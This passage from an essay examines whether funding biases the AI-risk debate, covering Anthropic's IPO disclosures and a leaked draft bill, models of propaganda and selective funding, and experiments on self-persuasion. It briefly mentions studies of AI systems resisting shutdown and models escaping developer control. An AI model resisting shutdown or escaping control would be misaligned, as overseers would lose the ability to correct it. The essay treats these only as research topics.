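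Advocacy is voluntary, unlike the disclosure of risks to investors. Amodei chooses whether to write an essay, how strongly to put the case and when to publish it, and he writes to change what readers think or what governments do. Those choices can reveal something about his beliefs or his interests. The duty to investors is also narrower, since it covers only harm to them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company said little about risks to everybody else.

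The wording of the warnings is more revealing than their presence. Before Anthropic filed its S-1, the newsletter The State of AI argued that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because it set the company apart from its rivals, and that legal liability would test how much of the talk was serious. In the filing, Anthropic attributed the idea to others as well as itself: "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in this impersonal form. He thinks it wanted the glamour of a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. The sentence is much milder than a warning of a 25% chance of disaster, though lawyers would have toned down any sentence on the subject.

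That mildness fits poorly with the theory that companies use talk of danger to impress investors, because investors were the intended readers. The founders' letter at the front of the prospectus fits the theory better, since it presents AI as so powerful that it "can be used for ill as well as good".

Investors may not care about extinction, because they can't profit from preparing for it. Mowshowitz jokes that if Anthropic killed everyone, its shares and its bonds would perform identically. An investor gains nothing by avoiding the company more likely to end the world, since his other investments would be worthless too. But a law that delays a product by six months lowers the value of one company's shares, and the investor is still alive to bear the loss. So an AI company can admit a risk of extinction with little effect on its share price, while even a modest rule can be expensive.

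*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that it had campaigned for regulation that could raise its costs, limit its products "or otherwise slow our growth", and that it expected to continue. The company also warned that its public positions could bring "political backlash". By then, the Trump administration had already barred it from the Pentagon and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. It is hard to know how far Anthropic's views on safety contributed to either decision, but a company in that position can't assume that its warnings will bring publicity without harming its business.

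Amodei also published his September essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The company had announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. Federal rules limit what a company may say during that period, and Anthropic later cited them when it declined to answer questions for the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The essay could have cost Anthropic billions if investors had believed that Amodei would slow the company down.

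### Positions on state and federal rules

A company's position on a particular law is better evidence of its interests than its position on AI risk in general, because a law would impose costs on it. The first real test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, so Lansing's statement that the company "publicly opposed" the bill is too simple. Musk said that California should probably pass it, although it would have applied to his own company.

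In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a weaker California law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic accuses the company of supporting oversight in public while lobbying against the strongest provisions, including enforcement before any harm has occurred. The critic also says that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, falsely claimed that New York's AI law would hurt small companies.

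Other parts of the industry tried to stop states from making such laws. Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and in July 2025 the Senate voted almost unanimously to drop it. That November, the White House drafted an executive order with a similar aim. Duffy (2025), in *Trump renews effort to block states from regulating AI*, noted that the draft's language resembled the argument by Altman and others in the industry that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. According to Hendrix (2025), in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, the draft also blamed state laws on people pursuing a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy".

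That phrase makes the theory of regulatory capture government policy, but the theory doesn't fit the industry's behaviour very well. If large AI companies had arranged these state laws to burden their smaller rivals, we would expect them to have defended the laws. Instead, OpenAI's chief executive argued against a patchwork of state rules, and its president helped fund the super PAC that wants light federal regulation. Anthropic is unusual among the leading laboratories in supporting state rules, and in June 2026 it wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate".

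The companies' rules for themselves follow a similar pattern. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, it removed that promise on 24 February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion, and replaced it with goals it described as ambitious but not binding. The timing suggests a link to the funding, but the decision may have had other causes, because a company that pauses alone can lose its place to a less careful one. *We Must Pace the Frontier* relies on the same reasoning. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators regardless of what other companies did, but, as Mowshowitz points out, it made the rest of the plan depend on the whole industry.

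### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been showing privately to a few congressional offices. The draft is the most useful piece of evidence about what an AI company wants when it accepts that AI could be catastrophic, because Anthropic wrote it.

The draft bill that Anthropic pitched would require developers of the most powerful models to test them, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would review each company regularly. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

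The government's power to stop a model was much narrower. It would apply only to a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency able to act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, adds that the department would have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work. Each order would expire after 45 days, and the department would then have to prove its case again. He doubts that a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would meet the test, since the danger might not count as "present or impending".

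The draft would also override state laws on safety plans, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the core of what California, Illinois and New York have passed. It listed the states' power to halt a dangerous model among the things to remove, but the leaked text didn't connect that clause to the part that overrides state law, so its effect was unclear.

Reactions to the draft were mostly hostile. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes critics including Ketan Ramakrishnan, who called it "astonishingly bad". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, concluded that business interests had won out over the company's stated concerns, and that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The draft was usually compared with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan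 House bill introduced that summer, which would give the government stronger powers to write rules and halt models.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, was less critical. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said that other leading laboratories hadn't offered as much. He thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on government rule-making and emergency shutdowns, but better on evaluators' access to information. He also suggested that Anthropic may have had a motive other than profit for cutting back some powers, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse them, and the current president had called Anthropic a radical left company.

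Wiblin takes that motive seriously but thinks the draft goes further than it requires. A company that feared the White House could leave the power to stop a model with the states, or let state attorneys general petition the court alongside the Commerce Department. The draft instead took power away from the states as well, which left the decision with one department and one judge. The objection is strong because fear of Trump would explain why the draft limits federal power to stop a model, but not why it also weakens the states' power.

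AI companies have a commercial reason to want weak powers to halt their models. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day, so an order that stopped all its sales for 45 days would cost it about $8 billion in revenue. The real cost would be smaller, because an order would normally cover a single model and customers could switch to an older one. But the company has also committed to spend roughly $500 billion on chips and data-centre capacity over the coming years, and it must pay for much of this even if it doesn't use it.

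The company answered in two days. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, wrote that the draft put ideas the company had published months earlier into legal language and didn't include everything it wanted in law. Some of Amodei's September proposals were too new to be included. According to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026), Cimino conceded that the wording on state law was not precise enough. He promised to reconsider the thresholds, clarify how the government could block a model and stop developers from seeking out the most lenient evaluator. Wiblin reports that Amodei conceded the company could have handled the matter better and attributed this to communication.

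Mowshowitz (2026) accepted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. But he argued that when a company circulates a bill, it is asking for that bill, so Anthropic must be roughly content with it. Wiblin noted that the promised changes would let states set standards for evaluators and require kill switches, but apparently wouldn't let them halt a model.

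80,000 Hours has received large grants from Open Philanthropy, whose founder was an early investor in Anthropic, yet Wiblin still told Anthropic's staff to speak up against the bill. This is one case against the worry that donors with shares in AI companies make their grantees less critical of those companies. Criticism was perhaps easy in this case, since the fault was specific and many people were already complaining.

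### Three explanations of the record

The simplest account is that industry dismisses the risk because the risk is bad for business. This fits Huang's and Nadella's remarks, and Zuckerberg's up to 2016, when we also have Metz's evidence of a motive. By 2026 Zuckerberg was citing safety as a reason to delay one of his own products, so the account now fits him less well. It does not fit Altman in 2015 or Amodei at any point. The industry reply usually depends on this account, which is mostly wrong about what the leaders of the laboratories closest to the technology say.

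A second account is that AI companies publicize the risk to make their products sound powerful or to win rules that hurt their rivals. The publicity explanation does fit Anthropic's image as the careful company, which appeals to customers and nervous recruits. But Altman warned less as OpenAI became a more attractive investment, and Anthropic used its mildest language when it was asking for money. Huang and Nadella could have made their products sound formidable by calling them dangerous, but they chose not to.

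A company can gain from rules that are too heavy for its rivals or too light for itself. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, a hostile opinion column, accuses Anthropic of seeking heavy rules for others, and points to its campaign to limit exports of advanced chips to China. Those limits would handicap Chinese competitors, whatever Amodei's reasons for seeking them. Sacks complained that the draft bill would harm start-ups. However, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the policy framework behind the draft covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue is above $500 million or its annual AI research budget is above $1 billion. Few start-ups come near either figure. The charge that Anthropic wants rules that are too light for itself is more plausible. A single national law with a weak brake, in place of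 several state laws, would suit Anthropic well, but it would suit OpenAI and Google just as much.

The best explanation is that companies admit the risk in general but resist constraints that would cost them a lot. This explains why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, why Altman could welcome a slower pace while objecting to a patchwork of state laws, and why the draft bill readily accepts paperwork requirements but strictly limits the power to stop a model. It also follows from how investors price risk, since share prices fall in response to a stop order but not to the risk of extinction.

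Even so, "resists" is too strong for some of Anthropic's conduct. It endorsed SB 53 and gave $40 million to a group that campaigns for stricter rules. It seems to accept rules whose costs are predictable and also fall on its competitors, but to resist giving anyone else the power to halt its work. A sincere company could reason the same way, because stopping alone may only hand the lead to a rival. That excuse works for the promise to pause, but not for a national law that would bind every rival equally.

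If this is right, AI companies have reason mainly to oppose binding rules, and to dispute arguments about AI risk only when those arguments lead to such rules. An executive can then agree that AI might kill everyone, adding to the published warnings, and still oppose a particular law. This may serve his company better than disputing the risk, since the company gains a reputation for candour and stays free of binding rules.

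A few cases fit none of these accounts. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the 2023 letter on extinction in the same spring that Nadella told a reporter he wasn't worried. They had the same employer and similar interests but reached opposite views. Musk has warned about extinction for more than a decade, paid for some of the warnings, supported a law that would have bound his own company and built one of the largest AI data centres in the world. Commercial interest might explain the data centre and conviction might explain the warnings, but no single motive explains both.

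## Models of how money shapes a body of published argument

Company leaders write only a small part of what people read about AI risk, and their statements show little about how money affects what everyone else writes. Philosophers of science have studied this effect with computer models, most of them inspired by tobacco and drug companies. The models contain simulated scientists who gather evidence and change their minds by fixed rules. The modeller can run the same community with and without an interested funder, which is impossible with a real case such as the tobacco industry in the 1950s. She also decides in advance which answer is true, so she can count how often the scientists end up wrong.

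### A propagandist who never lies

In December 1953 the heads of six American tobacco companies, alarmed by research linking cigarettes to cancer, decided to respond with their own research. Their new committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that stressed favourable findings and questioned the rest. It is hard to say how much this campaign delayed regulation, because smoking was popular anyway and the companies also gave money to politicians. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a model to test whether such a campaign could work on its own.

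The scientists in the model compare two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better than A or slightly worse. Each of them starts with a random degree of confidence in B. Every round then has four steps:

1. Scientists who think B is probably better give it to a fixed number of patients, such as ten. The others stick with A and learn nothing about B from their own patients.
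2. Each scientist revises her confidence in B, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. She does this by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
3. Policy makers, who treat no patients, apply the same rule to the results of the scientists they listen to. They begin sceptical, with an average confidence in B of 25%.
4. A propagandist looks at all the results, picks out those in which B failed more often than it worked, and sends only those to every policy maker.

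A run ends when every scientist is more than 99% sure that B is better, or when all of them have given up on it. Weatherall and his co-authors looked at the runs in which every scientist correctly settled on B, which were at least 90% of the total. Under many settings, the policy makers in those runs became nearly certain that A was better, even though nobody had faked or hidden a result. Without the propagandist, the policy makers lagged only slightly behind the scientists.

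The arithmetic for one of their settings, 20 scientists with ten patients each, shows how this happens. How far a study moves a reader depends only on its successes minus its failures. The average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, a margin of one for B. But with only ten patients per study, chance alone makes B fail more often than it works in about 26% of studies, and the average margin in those is three against B. When all 20 scientists are testing B, the propagandist can collect about five such studies a round, with a combined margin of about 16 against B. A policy maker who listens to ten scientists gets a margin of ten for B from them and 16 against it from the propagandist. Together, these cut her confidence in B from 25% to about 9% in one round.

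A policy maker would have to listen to 16 of the 20 scientists to break even, partly because she hears some of the unlucky studies twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the pattern stayed the same but the propagandist was weaker, especially against policy makers who listened to many scientists. By the same arithmetic, she would then need to listen to only nine scientists to break even, and listening to all 20 would make her immune.

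Listening to more scientists helped policy makers at every setting. Larger studies also helped. With 100 patients each, about 13% of studies point the wrong way and the average study favours B by a margin of ten, so a policy maker who listens to only two of the 20 scientists moves towards the truth. A bigger difference between the treatments also leaves the propagandist with fewer unlucky studies. Adding scientists to the field often makes things worse if policy makers still listen to the same number, because the propagandist has more unlucky studies to pick from. With 50 scientists, the propagandist's margin in the example rises from 16 to about 40.

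The length of the debate also matters. Earlier modelling by the philosopher Kevin Zollman suggested that slow agreement helps scientists by stopping them from settling too early on a wrong answer. In the model with a propagandist, slow agreement can harm everyone who relies on the scientists. If the propagandist gains ground in each round, every extra round of disagreement makes the policy makers more mistaken.

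Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist pay for studies. It runs honest trials but publishes only the results that help its case. If it can afford 1,000 patients, a single large study has less than one chance in a thousand of pointing the wrong way. A thousand studies of one patient each would produce about 450 failures, and the propagandist could publish only those. Real journals would reject a study of one patient, but many small studies would still serve the propagandist better than a few large ones. Even so, passing on other people's unlucky results was often more effective than producing new ones, particularly in a large field with a hard question. Passing on results is also cheaper and harder to object to.

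A journalist can cause a milder version of the problem without any bad motive. In another variant, a reporter replaces the propagandist and passes on one result supporting each treatment every round, much as American rules on balanced broadcasting required from 1949 to 1987. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but balanced reporting never made them more accurate, and for many parameter settings it slowed them considerably compared with a reporter who passed on everything, or even two results at random.

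### Choosing whom to fund

A funder can shape published research without a propagandist by choosing which researchers to support. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened with a class of heart drugs. In the late 1970s doctors knew that an irregular heartbeat came before most heart attacks, and some thought that steadying it with drugs would prevent the attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who first proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could be dangerous, and his group judged them by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat steadied, which took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less.

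The drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick test. Morganroth had been using the same methods before the companies paid him, so he hadn't changed them to please his funders. Winkle began testing the drugs more rigorously after he noticed a potentially deadly side effect, and the companies cancelled his contracts. The researchers they kept funding published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels, and scientists without industry money adopted the quick test too. In 1989 a large trial that counted deaths found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands. Many of the industry-funded researchers had leading roles in the trial that exposed the danger, which makes it hard to believe that the money had corrupted them.

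Holman and Bruner built their model to rule out the possibility that money had affected scientists without their noticing. In it, 20 scientists compare a useless drug with no treatment. Patients recover 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it. The scientists' methods differ slightly, so some see the drug succeed more often than it really does. They also run different numbers of trials in a round, from 50 to 100. Now and then one leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of an existing scientist, usually a productive one.

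The company funds any scientist whose method overestimates the drug's success rate by more than three percentage points, and the money pays for either 20 or 100 extra trials a round. Funding doesn't change a scientist's beliefs or methods, but only lets her run more trials. With 100 extra trials, a scientist of average output runs 175 instead of 75, so a newcomer is more than twice as likely to learn the job from her as from an unfunded colleague.

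Funding made the community less likely to settle on the better option, and the effect grew with the amount of money. Variety in the scientists' methods reduced accuracy even without funding, and funding reduced it further. When all the scientists used the same method, funding had no such effect because the company could not favor one method over another.

Holman and Bruner then added to their model an independent funder, such as a government science agency, that rewards the most productive scientists. This made the bias worse because the agency rewarded scientists whom the company's money had already made productive. The agency helped only when it ignored industry-funded trials.

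Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, pointed out that the company in that model knows from the start how each scientist's method will turn out, which no real company could know. In their own version, with 100 scientists, the company funds people, sees what they conclude, and becomes more willing to fund those whose conclusions suit it. The company could still turn the community against the true answer, most easily when methods varied a lot. A second funder that gave out money at random counteracted much of the effect.

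Their version has its own unrealistic assumption, that only funded scientists do research, so a company that is the sole funder controls all the new evidence. The assumption is nearly true for expensive drug trials but not for essays, which people can write without funding.

### How much a model can prove

In *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via Agent-Based Modeling*, Šešelja classes most models of this kind as theoretical abstractions, useful mainly for exploring ideas. Weatherall and colleagues claim somewhat more for theirs, arguing that it strengthens the historical case because historians have documented a campaign very similar to the one in the model. They grant that the model can't establish what the tobacco companies achieved.

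It is enough here to treat such models as counterexamples, as the Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* does. One of its targets is the belief that industry money corrupts science by corrupting researchers. Anyone who defends either side of the AI debate by saying that its authors are sincere relies on that belief. The models don't show how misleading a published record by sincere authors might be, because the size of the effect depends on settings that nobody has measured for AI risk.

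### A philanthropist in the same role

Neither model depends on the funder wanting profit. A foundation that fears an AI catastrophe could fund researchers whose methods already tend to produce alarming results, without interfering in their work. It could also pay for a newsletter that reports every worrying finding and no reassuring ones. Zócalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion* names both political and industrial groups among those who influence which evidence researchers produce and publish.

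Industrial selection may describe foundations better than AI companies. In Holman and Bruner's model, money increases the output of work that persuades people. A grant for essays does this, whereas a salary at an AI company pays an engineer to build products, and she may write less about AI risk than she did before. The model fits industry funding of academic research more closely. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue that technology companies already select academics in this way, and *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) measures researchers' ties to industry in one field.

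The result about independent funders also applies here. Suppose a government wants neutral advice on AI risk and appoints the most widely published authors on the subject. If donors paid for much of that publishing, the government will mostly appoint people the donors chose.

*Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) uses heart disease to illustrate how interested funders can also work on both sides at once. In the mid-twentieth century, the sugar industry paid for research on the harms of dietary fat, while egg and dairy groups paid for research on the harms of sugar. Fat and sugar may well both contribute to heart disease, and historians who examined the sugar money found little evidence that it directly altered the research. The two campaigns didn't cancel out, though, because a third cause that no industry cared about would have got less attention than either.

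Something similar could happen with AI. Foundations pay for work on the dangers of very powerful systems, and companies pay people to describe the benefits of such systems. Neither has much reason to fund the argument that AI is overhyped, so even with money on both sides, some of the strongest rebuttals might go unwritten.

O'Connor and Freeborn add that journalists' incentives, researchers' values and social media algorithms can distort what people see even when nobody intends it.

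### Where arguments differ from trials

Thirty essays that repeat the same argument contain only one argument, so they don't accumulate evidence the way thirty trials do. A single sound objection can also defeat all thirty essays, whereas a single trial can't outweigh thirty others. The models therefore mainly fit readers who can't check the arguments and instead count the serious people who make them.

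The models apply more directly to the parts of the risk case that rest on experiments. Suppose two researchers study whether AI systems resist being switched off. The first puts a system in an invented emergency where it has a strong reason to resist, and the second watches systems during ordinary use. The first will report more alarming numbers. Both methods are defensible, as the heartbeat test seemed to be, so a worried donor would have reason to fund the first researcher and a confident company the second.

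The heart drugs were eventually tested in a trial that counted deaths. No such trial is possible for AI risk, because nobody can repeat the development of AI many times and count how often it ends in catastrophe. If money has led people to overestimate or underestimate the risk, they could hold that view for a long time before events corrected it.

A modeller also knows which treatment is better, and so which party is the propagandist, but nobody knows this about AI risk. A foundation that passes on only worrying findings would mislead people if the risk is small, and would push them towards the truth by a poor method if it is large. If the evidence strongly favours one side, a fair record would be lopsided too. An even split of essays is therefore the wrong standard of fairness, for the same reason that the balanced reporter slowed people down.

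Another difference is that the policy makers in the first model trust everything they receive, while real readers discount sources they think have a stake in the conclusion. Weatherall and colleagues suggest such discounting as a possible defence, but warn that some sensible-looking rules for distrusting sources can leave a community permanently divided. In the AI debate, each side knows of a reason to distrust the other's money, so a reader who discounts only sources whose funding she dislikes will drift further towards the view she started with.

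Finally, a propagandist of the first kind needs existing material to pass on. A company that wanted to circulate rebuttals of the risk case would find few. It would have to pay for new ones, which is more expensive and easier to notice.

### A worked example

Neither model includes people who take a job and stop publishing, which is probably the most common way industry money affects written argument about AI. The example below is the author's own, and all its numbers are invented.

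In a simple model, a thousand people know enough to write about AI risk. Of these, 400 are convinced of the risk case and 600 aren't. Without any funding, 5% of each group write something, which produces 20 texts for the risk case and 30 against it, matching the split of opinion. Philanthropists then give grants to convinced writers, and 15% of that group now write. There are now 60 texts for the risk case and 30 against it, so the minority view has twice as many texts as the majority view.

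AI companies then hire half of each group. Of the 200 convinced people who stay outside, 15% still write, producing 30 texts. Of the 300 unconvinced people who stay outside, 5% still write, producing 15. The overall balance then depends on what the 500 employees write, if anything.

| Case | Texts for the risk case (outside + staff) | Texts against it (outside + staff) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
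| (a) All staff write less: 3% of the convinced, 1% of the unconvinced | 30 + 6 = 36 | 15 + 3 = 18 | 2 to 1 |
| (b) Only convinced staff go quiet: 3%, against 5% of the unconvinced | 30 + 6 = 36 | 15 + 15 = 30 | 1.2 to 1 |
| (c) Companies pay unconvinced staff to argue: 20% write | 30 + 6 = 36 | 15 + 60 = 75 | 0.5 to 1 |
| (d) As (a), but the job also changes the minds of 100 convinced staff | 30 + 3 = 33 | 15 + 4 = 19 | 1.7 to 1 |

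In case (a), the companies' hiring removes 36 of the 90 texts and leaves the ratio unchanged. The convinced staff may be quiet because they fear for their jobs (a silence effect), and the unconvinced because they have more valuable uses for their time (opportunity cost). Both have the same result, so industry money has made the debate smaller without making it fairer.

The industry reply is usually about case (b), where a company discourages its worried employees from speaking and the others carry on as before. This narrows the gap a lot but doesn't close it. Even if every worried employee stopped writing, the record would only reach 30 against 30.

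The rebuttals outnumber the texts they answer only in case (c). That requires more than 7% of the unconvinced staff to write, compared with the 5% who wrote when nobody was paid. People with demanding, well-paid jobs are unlikely to write more in their free time than they did before, so the companies would have to pay them to write. In this example, industry money reverses the written imbalance only if it pays for rebuttals. To learn whether companies do pay for rebuttals, we need to look at who writes them.

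The one exception would require the companies to hire far more people. With one-sided silence as in (b), the record would tip towards the rebuttals once the companies had hired more than five-eighths of both groups. But unconvinced staff would also have to keep writing at their old rate, and the pay that draws so many people into the industry is a strong reason for them to stop.

The result also depends on whom the companies hire, which the four cases hold fixed. Suppose the 500 employees include 400 unconvinced people and 100 convinced ones, because worried people refuse to build AI. With the writing rates in (a), the record becomes 48 texts against 14, more than three to one for the risk case. Hiring mostly sceptics therefore shifts the written record towards the risk case, because sceptics write less in company jobs. If the companies instead hire 300 convinced people and 200 unconvinced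 ones, the record is almost even, at 24 against 22. The founders of several leading laboratories accept the risk case, so this second mix isn't far-fetched for their companies, though it would fit a chipmaker less well.

In case (d) the job changes what people believe. Opinion among the thousand moves from 40:60 to 30:70, and the share of staff who are convinced falls from 40% to 20%. A survey would easily detect that change, but the written record hardly moves, from 36 texts against 18 to 33 against 19. The 100 people who changed their minds would have written only three texts between them, and now they write one on the other side. Someone counting essays would probably attribute the difference to chance.

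Grants had the opposite effect. They tripled the number of texts arguing the risk case but changed nobody's mind, so surveys before and after the grants would have found the same 400 people convinced.

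## Experiments on whether a paid position changes belief

In the invented example above, an AI job changed the minds of 100 employees. It is hard to tell whether this happens to real employees, because they chose their employers. If engineers at AI companies worry less about AI risk than engineers elsewhere, the job may have changed their minds (a belief effect), or worried engineers may never have applied (a selection effect). An experimenter can separate the two by assigning positions at random. Nobody can do that with careers, but economists have done it with smaller roles, such as speaking for one side of a debate or advising a client for a commission.

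### Debaters who defend a side chosen by lot

In *Self-Persuasion* (2021), later published in the American Economic Review, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters at four international debating tournaments. A lottery decided who defended and who attacked each motion, and speakers had 15 minutes to prepare. The motions covered subjects like geoengineering and the regulation of large technology companies.

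Just before each debate, speakers estimated how likely it was that a factual claim was true, where the claim would help one side if true. They also estimated the chance that the side defending the motion would win most of the debates on it in other rooms. Each speaker then divided a small sum between a neutral charity and one linked to the motion. Accurate estimates raised a speaker's chance of winning a prize of 5 to 50 euros, which gave speakers a reason to report what they believed.

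At the start of the tournament, the two groups' beliefs about the facts matched. After 15 minutes of preparation, speakers who had to defend the motion gave the facts that suited it a probability 7.2 percentage points higher than their opponents did, and they were 5.9 points more confident that it would win in other debates. The two groups' charity choices barely differed. Schwardmann and his co-authors call this shift in belief self-persuasion. Because the two sides moved in opposite directions, a typical speaker moved only three or four points from the view she would otherwise have held.

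Hearing the other side for an hour didn't clearly narrow the gap between speakers assigned to opposite sides, although they could name more opposing arguments afterwards. On the second day of the online tournaments, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% of its size straight after the debates. Left-leaning and right-leaning debaters also differed in their factual beliefs, by 4.6 points, but that gap shrank to 1.4 points during the debates. Many speakers were arguing against their own politics by then, whereas they had to keep defending the side the lottery gave them.

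More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about the facts, but just as much in their confidence about which side had the better case. The tournament judges predicted the bias in advance and slightly overestimated it, so debaters presumably know about it and are still biased.

On average, speakers thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this difference accounts for 44% of the shift in confidence, but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. They also found weak evidence that speakers whose beliefs already suited their side got better marks. If that is true outside debating, an organisation that wants persuasive advocates would have reason to hire people who already agree with it, and this selection would add to any effect the job has on belief.

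### Learning the role before or after the evidence

In a 1993 laboratory experiment, 160 people worked in pairs, with one playing the plaintiff and the other the defendant in a case about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both read the same file. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a judge would award and said what settlement would be fair. Those on the plaintiff's side expected an award $14,527 higher than those on the defendant's side did. Economists call this a self-serving bias, a tendency to judge facts or fairness in one's own favour. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had found something similar in a mock wage negotiation between a union and its employer.

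The 1993 result doesn't show when the bias arises. People might read the file fairly and then shade their answers, or their reading itself might be biased. To test this, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, repeated the lawsuit experiment with 94 people, telling some their role before they read the file and others only afterwards. Both groups had the same incentives when they answered, but plaintiffs and defendants disagreed much more if they had known their roles before reading. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, concluded that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information and that it causes negotiations to fail.

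The same thing happens with commissions. In *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020), advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission that depended on their recommendation. Those who learned about the commission before evaluating the investments gave more biased advice than those who learned about it afterwards. In an experiment with 900 online workers, the share who said the client would prefer the investment that paid them was 34 percentage points higher when they learned about the commission first. The researchers suggest that advisers deceive themselves to keep seeing themselves as ethical, which is harder once they have formed an honest opinion.

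Nobody paid the advisers for accuracy when they stated that belief, so some may have offered it as an excuse. An experiment by Chen and Gesche, included in the review by Schwardmann and colleagues, is more convincing on this point. Its 99 participants could later buy the investments for themselves, and those who had earned a commission for recommending one were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it. People who were only pretending to believe in the investment would have had no reason to choose it for themselves.

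### How well the effects have held up

In 2021 Schwardmann and colleagues knew of only one exact replication in this literature. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the lawsuit experiment on timing and found the same pattern, with an effect about half as large. The table gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.2 is small, and an effect of 1 is very large.

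| Experiment | Participants | What differed between the groups | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and Loewenstein | 40 | Union or employer | Fair wage | 0.78 |
| Mock lawsuit, 1993 | 160 | Plaintiff or defendant | Fair settlement; judge's award | 1.09; 0.83 |
| Babcock and colleagues, 1995 | 94 | Role known before or after reading | Disagreement on the same two questions | 1.09; 0.93 |
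| Hippel and Hoeppner | Laboratory replication | As in 1995 | As in 1995 | 0.65; 0.39 |
| Chen and Gesche | 99 | Commission or none | Own purchase | 1.15 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | 473 | Side of the motion | Facts; confidence | 0.26; 0.23 |

Across its three measures, the debating study found effects about a fifth as large as the laboratory average. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the laboratory effects are larger because journals prefer striking results and because laboratory researchers may have picked cases that left plenty of room for bias. Within the tournaments, the effect on factual beliefs was more than three times the average for a motion on private military companies and close to zero for several others, so these results don't show how large it would be for AI risk.

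### Returning a favour without changing one's mind

Money can also change what people do without changing their beliefs. In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2017) paid students a fixed wage to choose, on behalf of another student, between simple lotteries offered by two sellers. One seller could first send the chooser a gift worth a tenth of that wage. He had to decide whether to send it before he knew how good his lottery would be, so the gift was not evidence of its quality.

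In a 2012 version of the paper with 356 participants, Malmendier and Schmidt report that choosers took this seller's product 34% of the time when gifts were impossible and 68% of the time after a gift. When the seller could have sent a gift but didn't, they took it only 21% of the time. The researchers then paid the choosers to estimate how often they had picked what the client wanted. On average their estimates were accurate, so they had knowingly favoured the giver. But they thought gifts had swayed other choosers more than themselves. Similarly, in an older survey of medical residents, 39% thought drug companies' gifts affected their own prescribing, while 84% thought they affected other doctors' prescribing.

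Telling the clients about the gift made no difference. *You owe me* (2017), a summary from the American Economic Association, reports that the finished study had 740 participants and that Schmidt thinks some fields should abolish such gifts.

A writer who notices a flaw in her funder's argument and chooses another subject is behaving like these students, as is a professor who softens a paper because a company lent him computing power, since neither has changed their beliefs. Applying the effect of the missing gift to AI is speculative, but it suggests that an author whom a foundation has turned down may become harsher about its cause than someone who never applied. Both sides overlook this possibility.

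### Joining a company, or taking a grant

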